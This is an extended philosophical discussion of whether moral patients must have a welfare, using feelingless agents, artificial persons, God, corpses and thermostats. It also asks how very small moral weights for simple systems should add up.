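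On the broad reading, "can be set back" means only "can be damaged", and the objection is unlikely to succeed because nearly everything can be damaged. The condition requires only that a moral patient can be damaged, not that every wrong damages something. A wife whose husband secretly reads her diary therefore meets it, even if he wrongs her without damaging anything. An exception would have to be a very unusual being, such as a perfect God.

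On the narrow reading, a moral patient must have interests, so that events can be good or bad for it. Some philosophers deny this, and one detailed argument against it concerns an agent with plans but no feelings.

### An agent who feels nothing

Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, starts from Warren Quinn's distinction between two parts of morality. The morality of humanity, in the sense of being humane, requires people to care about the welfare of others, including animals. The morality of respect requires people to let rational agents run their own lives, even badly. Both protect an ordinary adult, but perhaps only the morality of humanity protects a mouse. Mogensen asks whether there could be a being whom only the morality of respect protects.

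His example is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She is autonomous, which means that she governs herself:

- She decides what to do by reflecting on it, and does not blindly follow impulses.
- She makes judgements about what is good or right, and they guide her actions. These judgements are coherent and reasonably accurate.
- She is competent at finding out about the world, her options and their likely results.
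- Nobody has given her fixed values by a method that bypassed her control over her own mind.

Mogensen claims that being like this is sufficient for autonomy, without claiming that it is necessary. He then argues that an agent like this need not have a welfare.

1. Nothing can be good or bad for a being that is incapable of affective states, such as emotions, moods, pleasure and pain.
2. A being could fit the description of Artemis and be incapable of affective states.
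3. So a being could be autonomous although nothing was good or bad for it.

Most theories of welfare support (1). Hedonism obviously does, and so do desire theories if the relevant desires involve some positive emotion, as Mogensen argued in his earlier paper. Many goods on objective lists, such as loving relationships and the appreciation of beauty, also involve feeling. More generally, something can't be good for someone if she feels nothing at all about it, and Artemis feels nothing about anything.

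The philosopher Dale Dorsey accepts that what is good for a person must engage her, but denies that this requires feeling. He imagines Stan, a lawyer so burnt out that he feels nothing at the thought of moving to a small town near his family. Stan still judges that the move would be good for him, and Dorsey thinks he values it. Mogensen replies that Stan is still disposed to have the feeling and that burnout is only hiding it. Suppose instead that Stan thrives in the city, and that whenever he visits the town he turns glum and can hardly get out of bed. His belief that the move would be best for him then seems mistaken. That is plausible, but Stan's glumness is itself bad for him, so the example doesn't show what could be good for someone who had no feelings either way.

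The main doubt about (2) is what would move Artemis to act. Quinn's man who turns on every radio is disposed to act but has no sensible reason to. Quinn thought this was because the man doesn't think anything good will come of it. Artemis does think that good will come of her actions, so they make sense even though she feels nothing. Some philosophers hold that emotions are judgements of value, but Mogensen points out that they mean judgements made in a particular way, for example hastily and dogmatically. Artemis can make hers calmly, so this view doesn't imply that she has emotions.

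The remaining theories hold that some things are good for a being whether or not it feels anything. Mogensen needs only one possible agent without a welfare, so he can add details to his example. If the theory is that knowledge is good for whoever has it, he can suppose that Artemis never fully believes anything and is only more or less confident, so she arguably knows nothing. If the theory is that living things benefit from developing their natural capacities, he can suppose that she isn't alive. He admits that some philosophers think governing oneself is good for a person, and he has no similar answer to them. If they are right, every autonomous agent has a welfare and (1) is false.

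### Meat in the stew

Artemis is a counterexample only if someone can wrong her. Mogensen first argues from what people owe each other. If a man secretly adds meat to his vegan housemate's lentil stew because he thinks she needs the protein, in amounts too small for her to notice, he wrongs her even if the meat is good for her.

Respect for autonomy covers aims that have nothing to do with the agent's own good. For example, adding meat to a housemate's food is wrong whether she avoids meat for her own health or for moral reasons. This counts against a possible objection, that people should respect each other's choices only because everyone should be free to pursue what she thinks is best for herself. Artemis makes no choices about what is best for herself, because she knows that nothing is good or bad for her, but she can still have aims unrelated to her own good.

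The housemate does have a welfare, though, and it might be part of what qualifies her for respect. Her choices might be the reason not to interfere, but only if things can also go well or badly for her, just as striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen. Mogensen considers a similar view about consciousness, on which autonomy matters only in conscious beings. He worries that this view resembles prejudice, because the same interference would matter when done to one group but not to another. A welfare requirement is open to the same worry unless there is a good reason for it.

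His other argument avoids this problem because it concerns beings who have no welfare if (1) is true. They are Chalmers's Vulcans, who think and pursue goals consciously but have no good or bad feelings. Mogensen asks whether it would be permissible to kill any number of them to give a hamster a juicy huckleberry. He thinks it would be wrong, and his case relies heavily on this example.

Autonomy explains the judgement in a way that also fits the killing of human beings. It is seriously wrong to kill someone painlessly against her wishes, even if she is so badly off that living longer would not make her life better overall. Killing someone old or depressed also seems no less wrong than killing someone young and happy, except perhaps in extreme cases. So killing people doesn't seem to be wrong mainly because of the welfare they lose.

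There are other possible explanations of why Vulcans matter. Chalmers thinks they matter because they are conscious. Mogensen replies by imagining a creature fixed to the sea bed whose whole mental life is one low, muffled tone. It isn't obvious that this creature matters more than an unconscious organism beside it, and if it does, the difference is small. Declan Smithies suggests that Vulcans might matter only because others value them. But killing them seems wrong even if nobody with feelings values them.

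Mogensen warns, about Kagan's robots, that people naturally suppose that anyone who pleads must feel something. A similar problem arises here, because it is hard to imagine a Vulcan who devotes her life to science without supposing that she would be disappointed if her experiments failed. If readers object to killing her partly because they picture that disappointment, their reaction is weaker evidence about someone who feels nothing. The hamster case is better evidence than the robot case, since nobody in it pleads or shows distress, but the difficulty remains.

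### Persons who feel nothing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, also base moral status on higher capacities instead of sentience. They start from John Rawls's political philosophy, in which people count as free and equal citizens because they have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, which includes the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and keep to them even when breaking them would be to one's advantage. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, or a view of what makes a life worthwhile. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They don't think any existing system has both powers.

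They explain why a person needs a conception of the good by imagining someone who has a sense of justice but no such conception. She would have no ends for others to advance or impede, so nobody would need to justify their actions to her. On this account, what others advance or impede are a person's ends, which need not include her own happiness. An artist, for example, may care only about her work.

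The paper keeps welfare in its account of moral status and considers the objection that nothing can go well or badly for a machine that feels nothing, just as it isn't good for a spreadsheet to calculate a profit rather than a loss. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that, on several theories of welfare, things could go better or worse for such a machine depending on whether it achieved its goals. An objector may add that the machine would feel nothing about its achievements. They reply that philosophers raised this worry to stop theorists from telling people what is good for them, and that it would be perverse to use it against an agent that had worked out its own view of its good.

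This reply rejects premise (1) of Mogensen's argument. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't base a person's claims on welfare either. They follow Rawls in holding that a citizen's claim to resources doesn't grow with the intensity of her desires, and that citizens have claims because they set their own ends. If they are right, a person's moral status doesn't rest on her welfare, but every person might still have a welfare. Only someone who accepts both their view and (1) can use their artificial persons as examples of moral patients without a welfare.

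They also argue that citizens should not build a disputed theory of mind or welfare into their shared idea of a person. That is a good reason for a state to be cautious about denying rights. It is less helpful for deciding whether destroying such a machine wrongs it, because a theory can be true even if citizens have good reasons not to enforce it.

### Whether a thwarted plan sets back an interest

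By contrast, DeGrazia (2022) argues in *Robots with Moral Status?* that having interests is part of what moral status is, as the chapter *Moral Status* also does. He reasons that others can act for a being's sake only if it has interests. He also thinks that only sentient beings have interests, because a being that finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant cannot care what happens to it. On this view, a robot that thought consciously but had no desires, moods or feelings would lack moral status.

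DeGrazia discusses a case that Frances Kamm put to him, in which angel-like beings never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant but prefer to act in accordance with the moral law. Anyone who stops them from doing so seems to thwart an interest of theirs. Kamm's case challenges the sentience requirement, but someone who ties moral status to interests could also use it to answer Mogensen. If frustrating an autonomous will by itself sets back an interest, Artemis has interests and is not a counterexample.

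DeGrazia resists the challenge. If the angels care whether they succeed, he says, they will tend to feel frustrated when they fail, so they are sentient. If they feel nothing, they are invulnerable and have no interests. He suggests that much of the point of ascribing moral status is to mark that some beings are vulnerable. This gives him a reason to require a welfare, so the charge of prejudice is less persuasive against him.

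Artemis is probably not invulnerable, however. Someone could lock her up, lie to her or erase half her memory, and she would judge that the work she thought worth doing had failed. She is indifferent only in the sense that she has no feelings about it. DeGrazia holds his view tentatively and offers an amendment for readers who disagree. On the amended view, a being with interests and moral status must be conscious, and must either be sentient or have values.

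The amendment broadens the meaning of "interest". DeGrazia explains a being's sake as its self-interested standpoint. But suppose Artemis spends years trying to save a coral reef she will never visit, and someone steals the money she has raised. The theft sets back her plan, yet if (1) is true, it isn't bad for her. If every thwarted plan counts as a setback to an interest, Artemis has interests, but it no longer follows that she has a welfare. Mogensen and someone who accepts the amendment could then agree that Artemis has moral status, provided she is conscious, and would differ mainly about what to call an interest.

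Whether Artemis has a welfare still affects what people owe her. Mogensen observes that someone who asks for money to buy food or medicine has some claim on others, but someone who wants the same sum to give to his church does not, even if he cares more about his church than about eating. If Artemis has plans but no welfare, people ought not to interfere with her, but they may have a much weaker duty to help her.

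A moral rule that protected values would not protect a thermostat, because a thermostat has never judged that 20 °C is worth achieving and can't reconsider that target. Even a thermostat that adjusts its own control rule after overshooting does so only to reach the temperature that someone else chose.

### God and the dead

Floridi's counterexample to Taylor is of a different kind. It describes a God who deserves respect although nothing can benefit or harm God. If nothing can damage God either, the example threatens the condition on both the broad and the narrow reading. The example may work even if God does not exist, because a claim about what every possible moral patient must have is false if there could be a single exception.

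DeGrazia answers that a perfect, omnipotent God would be worthy of reverence but would have no moral status, just as someone without a body has no need of clothing. A person can revere something without owing it anything, as a climber can be in awe of a mountain. To show that God would have moral status, Floridi therefore needs an example in which somebody wrongs God.

A believer could offer God as an example of a being that can be wronged but not harmed. Suppose a man vows to God that he will give a tenth of his income to the poor, and then keeps the money. Many believers would say that he has wronged God as well as the poor, although God has lost nothing. This makes sense, because breaking a promise to someone can wrong them without harming them. But the example will persuade only those who already think that people can owe things to God. Many of them also think that God is grieved when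 people do wrong, in which case God can be affected.

Even if the example succeeds, it may not show that a moral patient can lack a welfare. Lee's imaginary being, Zero, has a welfare level that is always zero. A perfect God might similarly have a welfare that is always as high as possible, so that nothing could advance it or set it back.

A corpse, a more familiar case, meets the condition on the broad reading because people can damage it. It fails on the narrow reading, since nothing is good or bad for it now. Many people still believe that a corpse deserves respect, and if people owe that respect to the corpse itself, a moral patient need not have a welfare.

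People may owe respect for a dead body to the person who died. Suppose that two sisters die, and one has asked for cremation and the other for burial. Respect requires cremating one body and forbids cremating the other, even if the bodies are alike in every relevant way. The sisters' wishes explain the difference. This fits a view Himma describes, that a body deserves respect because of who the person was. The sisters had a welfare when they formed those wishes, so they are not examples of moral patients who never had one. DeGrazia denies that the body itself has moral status, because it has no mental life and therefore no interests. He says that if someone convinced him a dead body was sentient, he would accept that it had moral status.

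A better counterexample would be a body that had never belonged to anyone with wishes or feelings, as Floridi intends Mary's to be. But people's intuitions about such bodies are much less firm.

### The defender's choice

A defender of an information-based criterion might want having "states that can be advanced or set back" to be both necessary and sufficient for moral status, but neither of the two readings makes it both.

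| Case | Can be damaged | Things can be good or bad for it | Someone owes it a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded thermostat | Yes | No, on the usual view | Hardly anyone thinks so |
| Mouse | Yes | Yes | Many people think so |
| Artemis | Yes | No, if welfare requires feeling | Yes, if autonomy is enough |
| Corpse | Yes | No | Disputed |
| God whom nothing can affect | No | No | Disputed |

On the broad reading, the condition is very likely necessary for being a moral patient, since only God fails to meet it. But it is absurd as a sufficient condition, because it would make thermostats, rocks and lint moral patients.

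On the narrow reading, the condition is much more plausibly sufficient for moral status. DeGrazia admits that he can't prove that every being with interests has moral status, but he asks how a being with interests and experiences of its own could lack it. But the condition may no longer be necessary, because Artemis might be a moral patient without meeting it. The defender could reasonably claim only that interests are sufficient, but she could not then argue that a thermostat lacks moral status simply because it lacks interests. She would also have to show that it has no other basis for moral status, such as autonomy.

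On the narrow reading, moral status also no longer follows from informational organisation alone. A thermostat's loss of information doesn't show that anything bad has happened to it. The defender needs a theory of welfare to say which organised systems have interests, and that theory will determine which of them are moral patients.

A defender of an information-based criterion might appeal to autonomy instead of welfare. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe the two moral powers largely in terms of what a system can reliably do, so the right organisation might be enough to produce them. But such a system would matter because it governed itself, and most systems whose states can be improved or damaged do not govern themselves.

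Organisation may not be enough even for autonomy. Mogensen discusses people with blindsight, who can reliably guess whether an object is present in part of their visual field although they have no experience of seeing it. They don't seem justified in believing that the object is there. If perception justifies beliefs only through experience, a system without experience could not form rational beliefs about its surroundings by perceiving them, which would make it hard for the system to be autonomous. Mogensen offers this only as a plausible argument. If it is sound, a defender who relied on autonomy would also have to show that the right organisation produces experience.

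## Whether a very small moral weight answers the objection

A defender who can't find a good reason to exclude thermostats can include them and say that they hardly matter, as Floridi does. In 2002 he described the worth of information objects as "possibly quite minimal" and the respect people owe them as equally minimal. By respect he meant careful, appreciative attention that doesn't depend on what one can get from the thing. He also says that other considerations can easily override it.

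A moral claim can be overridable without being minimal. A woman who has promised to drive a friend to the airport may break that promise in order to take an injured child to hospital, but not in order to watch television. A thermostat's claim would be minimal, because it would have to give way to almost anything.

### What a minimal claim forbids

Himma is right that even the weakest moral status must rule out at least one reason for destroying a thing, though he allows that very many reasons might be acceptable. Forbidding only destruction for no reason would rule out very little, because people seldom destroy things for no reason. A boy who breaks windscreens at a dump, for example, does it because he enjoys it. If enjoyment is a good enough reason, a thermostat's status will almost never affect what anyone may do. If it isn't, then someone who crushes old appliances in a hydraulic press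 to entertain an audience wrongs every one of them.

A minimal claim could also matter when respecting it requires no sacrifice. Sebo and Long suggest in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* that a tiny risk of stubbing a toe may not be worth a detour around the couch, but might be a reason to choose another path that is just as direct. Likewise, if a thermostat had a minimal claim, someone clearing out a house would have a slight reason to put it in a box rather than smash it, provided both were equally easy.

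Giving a thermostat a very small moral weight conflicts with the critic's premise that nobody owes a thermostat anything, since a very small duty is still a duty. But the small weight may explain why the premise seems true even if it is false. People's intuitions may fail to register a claim as small as a thermostat's, just as a kitchen scale shows zero when it holds a single grain of salt. A critic would probably answer that adding more grains eventually changes the reading, while imagining more thermostats doesn't make it seem that anyone owes them anything.

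### A person and a vat of toxic waste

Brey objects that if things have worth only as information objects, they all have the same worth. A play by Shakespeare would then have no more worth than a trashy novel, and a person no more than a vat of toxic waste. He expects the reply that some things have additional worth, and answers that any additional worth must come from outside the theory. So at best the theory gives people very little guidance, and at worst it requires them to protect the vat as carefully as the person.

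Floridi answered a similar worry from John Barker in 2009. Descartes held that all physical things take up space, and nobody infers from this that they are all the same size. Likewise, everything can have some worth without having equal worth. Floridi says that nobody could think a spider's life deserves as much respect as a human life, or a grain of sand as much as the whole earth.

The comparison between a house and a box shows that everything can have some worth without having equal worth. But a house is bigger than a box because it has more of the property they share, which is size. For the comparison to answer Brey, a person would have to be more of an information object than a vat is, and Floridi has no measure of that and doesn't want one.

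Floridi does offer a standard by which a thing's status rises with its contribution to the welfare of the infosphere. God, if there is one, ranks at the top, and a biological virus ranks near the bottom. This is a better answer to Brey because the standard belongs to Floridi's own theory. However, it ranks things by what they do for other things. A thermostat in a hospital would rank above the same model in an empty house, which is plausible only as a claim about its usefulness. The standard would also rank a bedridden man who can do little for anyone below his nurse, which is much harder to accept.

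If Floridi appeals instead to life, sentience and reason, Himma's reply is that every rival theorist can do the same. A little algebra shows how much this concedes. Let b be the worth that everything has as an information object, and let p and v be the extra worth of the person and the vat. The difference between them is

(b + p) − (b + v) = p − v.

The term b cancels out of the comparison. Someone who thinks b is zero, but agrees about life, sentience and reason, will therefore rank the person and the vat in the same order and by the same margin. The worth of information objects can affect a decision only when nothing else is at stake, as on the empty site, or when one side has more things than the other.

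### A billion thermostats

Suppose that a person has a moral weight of 1 and a thermostat has a moral weight of one billionth, and that destroying either is bad in proportion to its weight. If the weights simply add up, destroying a billion thermostats is as bad as killing one person. A smaller weight only raises the number of thermostats required, to a trillion if each has a weight of one trillionth.

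Much smaller numbers of thermostats are a problem when less than a life is at stake. Suppose that a bad headache is a millionth as bad as a death. At a billionth of a life each, 1,000 thermostats weigh as much as the headache. A contractor about to demolish a tower of 1,001 flats, each with a thermostat, would then have to put up with the headache if that would save all the thermostats, even if nobody would ever use them again.

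Floridi would reject the arithmetic because he thinks judgements about moral worth call for practical wisdom, "not a pocket calculator". But the problem doesn't depend on the exact figures. If each thermostat counts for something, each additional one counts as much as the last, and nothing limits the total, then some number of them will outweigh a person. Floridi also describes a good life as one in which a person does more good than evil, so he needs some way to add up small wrongs.

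It is also unclear what to count. Floridi says that an information object can consist of simpler information objects, and a thermostat has a coil, a switch, a dial and roughly 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom weighed a billionth of a person, one thermostat would weigh as much as a million billion people. Counting a person's atoms too would rank the person above the thermostat, but below a large boulder, which has more atoms. Floridi could say that a thing's parts don't count separately, but he would have to explain why a coil has moral worth on a workbench and loses it inside a thermostat.

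### Three ways to limit the total

A defender can avoid these results by changing how the weights combine, or by giving the simplest things no weight.

| Rule | A billion thermostats against one person | Does the passer-by wrong the discarded thermostat? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the weights | Equal | Yes, very slightly |
| Rank persons strictly above thermostats | The person always wins | Yes, very slightly |
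| Cap the thermostats' total at 0.001 | The person wins by about 1,000 to 1 | Yes, very slightly |
| Give thermostats a weight of zero | The person wins | No |

On a strict ranking, no number of thermostats can outweigh a person. The defender has to decide which of a person's claims take priority. If all of them do, thermostats matter only when no person has even a trivial interest at stake. If only serious claims do, thermostats could outweigh a headache but never a life. This second version is more appealing, but it is inconsistent with believing both that 1,000 thermostats matter as much as a headache and that a million headaches are as bad as a death, which together imply that a billion thermostats matter as much as a life. The defender can avoid this by denying that any number of headaches is as bad as a death. Many people would agree with her, but they reached that view by thinking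 about people, and she would be using it to defend a view about thermostats.

A cap lets each additional thermostat add less than the one before. For example, the weight of n thermostats might be

T(n) = 0.001 × n / (n + 1,000,000).

One thermostat then weighs about a billionth, a million weigh 0.0005, and no number of them reaches 0.001. But this makes a thermostat's weight depend on how many others there are. Once there are a billion, the next one adds only about a millionth of what the first did. If people owe something to each thermostat for its own sake, it is strange for them to owe it less because a factory has made more. The cap also has to cover all simple things together. If thermostats, corkscrews, pebbles and every other kind each had a separate cap of 0.001, a little over a thousand kinds could still outweigh a person.

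A threshold rule gives no weight to anything below a certain level. It is the only one of these rules under which the passer-by does not wrong the thermostat, so a defender who adopts it no longer accepts the thermostat as a moral patient.

### Where to put a threshold

Suppose a defender requires at least 10 bits of semantic information. An ordinary thermostat fails the test, but so does a creature with 9 bits, and it is hard to see why the tenth bit would matter so much. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) examines this problem for any property that comes in degrees. In the paper, a threshold is arbitrary if nobody has a sufficient reason to put it at one degree instead of a slightly higher or lower one.

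Many philosophers reply that such thresholds are merely vague. A threshold is vague if some degrees clearly give a being moral status, others clearly don't, and there is no fact of the matter about those in between. Nobody can say exactly which age makes a person mature enough to vote, but 3 is clearly too young and 30 is clearly old enough. The paper rejects this reply for two reasons. First, the vague range has edges of its own, so one being will fall just inside it and an almost identical one just outside. Second, vagueness is harmless in a parent's instruction to come in when it gets dark, but not in a threshold that determines whether a being has any claims at all.

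Shelly Kagan hopes to avoid choosing how much autonomy moral standing requires by giving some standing to any being with any autonomy at all. According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, this only moves the problem, because autonomy depends on capacities such as memory and understanding, which also come in degrees. Nobody has an account of autonomy precise enough to determine how much of each is needed for the smallest amount of it. Some thresholds do have a good explanation. Temperature also comes in degrees, but the structure of water's molecules explains why it freezes at a particular one.

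The paper's own proposal is to keep thresholds but make them matter less. Crossing one should make only a moderate difference, and large differences in status should depend on how far apart two beings are. If the threshold is at 5, the interests of a being at 6 might count twice as much as those of a being at 4, but not vastly more. So if a dolphin is just below the threshold for being a person and a three-year-old child is just above it, the child's interests can't count for very much more than the dolphin's.

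This proposal helps a defender who wants to exclude thermostats, because a person is so far above any plausible threshold that the threshold's exact position hardly affects the comparison. But it also implies that the simplest moral patients, just above the lowest threshold, should have only a little weight. If those are tiny worms, there are a great many of them, and enough worms could outweigh a person just as the thermostats did. A threshold therefore excludes thermostats without solving the problem of large numbers. That result may be easier to accept for worms, since a worm might at least feel something.

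A critic who thinks that moral status requires feeling can exclude thermostats more easily because, on the usual view, they have no feeling at all. A thermostat does have some information, so the defender of an information-based criterion must explain why that amount is not enough for moral status.

### Accepting that simple systems matter a little

In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), Brian Tomasik discussed simple programs that try out actions and become more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward. He argued that these programs already have a very small but real degree of ethical importance. He didn't think they were a top priority, but he expected them to become more important as people used more of them.

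Tomasik's argument doesn't apply directly to an ordinary thermostat, which doesn't learn from reward. But he shows that someone can accept small weights without embarrassment. If a billion simple systems together matter as much as one person, he can treat that as a discovery about the systems, just as someone who starts to care about insects may be startled by how many there are. A critic will find this much less believable for thermostats than for insects, and Tomasik's reasons for caring about learning programs, which include their similarity to animal brains, support the critic on that point.

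Tomasik gives two reasons for his conclusion. If sentience comes in degrees, simple programs may have a little of it, which is a reason to give them a small moral weight. If a thing is either sentient or not, there is still some chance that the programs are, which is a reason to give them a small probability of having a larger weight.

### A small weight and a small chance

Sebo and Long argue that people should give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, just as a driver should consider even a low risk of killing someone. For the sake of argument, they set the threshold for a non-negligible chance at one in a thousand, though they think the true threshold is much lower. They report that philosophers usually put it between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion.

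Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that thermostats matter as much as people, and otherwise they don't matter at all. A thermostat's expected weight is then one billionth of a person's, but this is very different from being certain that a thermostat matters one billionth as much as a person.

| | Each thermostat certainly has a billionth of a person's weight | There is a one-in-a-billion chance that all thermostats have full weight |
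|---|---|---|
| Expected weight of a billion thermostats | 1 | 1 |
| Result of destroying them | As bad as one death | Almost certainly no harm to them, but otherwise as bad as a billion deaths |
| "Nobody owes a thermostat anything" | False | Almost certainly true |

Thermostats' chances of mattering morally are correlated, because thermostats are so alike that if one matters, they probably all do. If each of the billion thermostats had an independent one-in-a-billion chance, the probability that at least one mattered would be about 63%.

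Someone who gives thermostats only a small chance of mattering can therefore accept the thermostat objection. She thinks the critic's premise is very probably true and a criterion that makes thermostats moral patients is very probably false. She may still handle thermostats with a little care in case she is wrong. Sebo and Long distinguish saying that a being has moral standing from saying that people should treat it as if it did. She could also change her mind if scientists learned more about which systems are conscious. No such discovery would affect Floridi's claim that thermostats deserve respect whether or not they are conscious.

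She may also be entitled to ignore a chance of one in a billion. On what Sebo and Long call the low threshold view, people may neglect risks below a certain probability, and their figure is one in a thousand. This view doesn't make the threshold for moral status any less arbitrary, since it concerns how to act when one is unsure, not which beings matter. It also doesn't help someone who is certain that each thermostat has a tiny moral weight, because she has no small probability to neglect.

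If the chance is not negligible, the thermostat's moral weight depends greatly on how people deal with that chance. On one version of the precautionary principle, they should assume that the harm will occur, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that a thermostat matters as much as a person would mean treating it like one. On the expected value principle, they should multiply the chance by the moral weight, so the thermostat would get a thousandth of a person's weight. Most people would still find that far too high, since 1,000 thermostats would then matter as much as one person.

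Sebo and Long suggest that a being's moral weight can depend both on how likely it is to be conscious and on how much welfare it could have if it were, which would reduce a thermostat's weight further. David Chalmers thought that if a thermostat has any experience at all, that experience is extremely simple. So even someone who gives a thermostat a one in a thousand chance of being conscious might think it could have at most a millionth of a person's welfare. Multiplying the two gives a weight of one billionth again, so the problem of large numbers returns.

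But a thermostat could be conscious and still not be harmed by being crushed. In one of Sebo and Long's examples, a being has a one-in-forty chance of having moral standing, and an action has a one-in-forty chance of harming it if it does. The chance of harm is then one in 1,600, which is below their threshold. Besides, nobody would have any idea what a thermostat's attitudes were, as Basl says of machines. The passer-by has no more reason to expect crushing the thermostat to harm it than to benefit it, so the possible harm and benefit may cancel out.

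Floridi's remark that it may be better to include too much than to discriminate is also an argument about the risk of error. It supports some caution about things that might matter, but gives no reason to think that everything matters slightly. Sebo and Long agree that wrongly excluding a being may be worse than wrongly including one, partly because people have often treated animals and each other as mere objects. However, unlike a discarded thermostat, those victims could show that they were suffering. Including too much may also lead people to neglect beings that have interests for the sake of things that have none.
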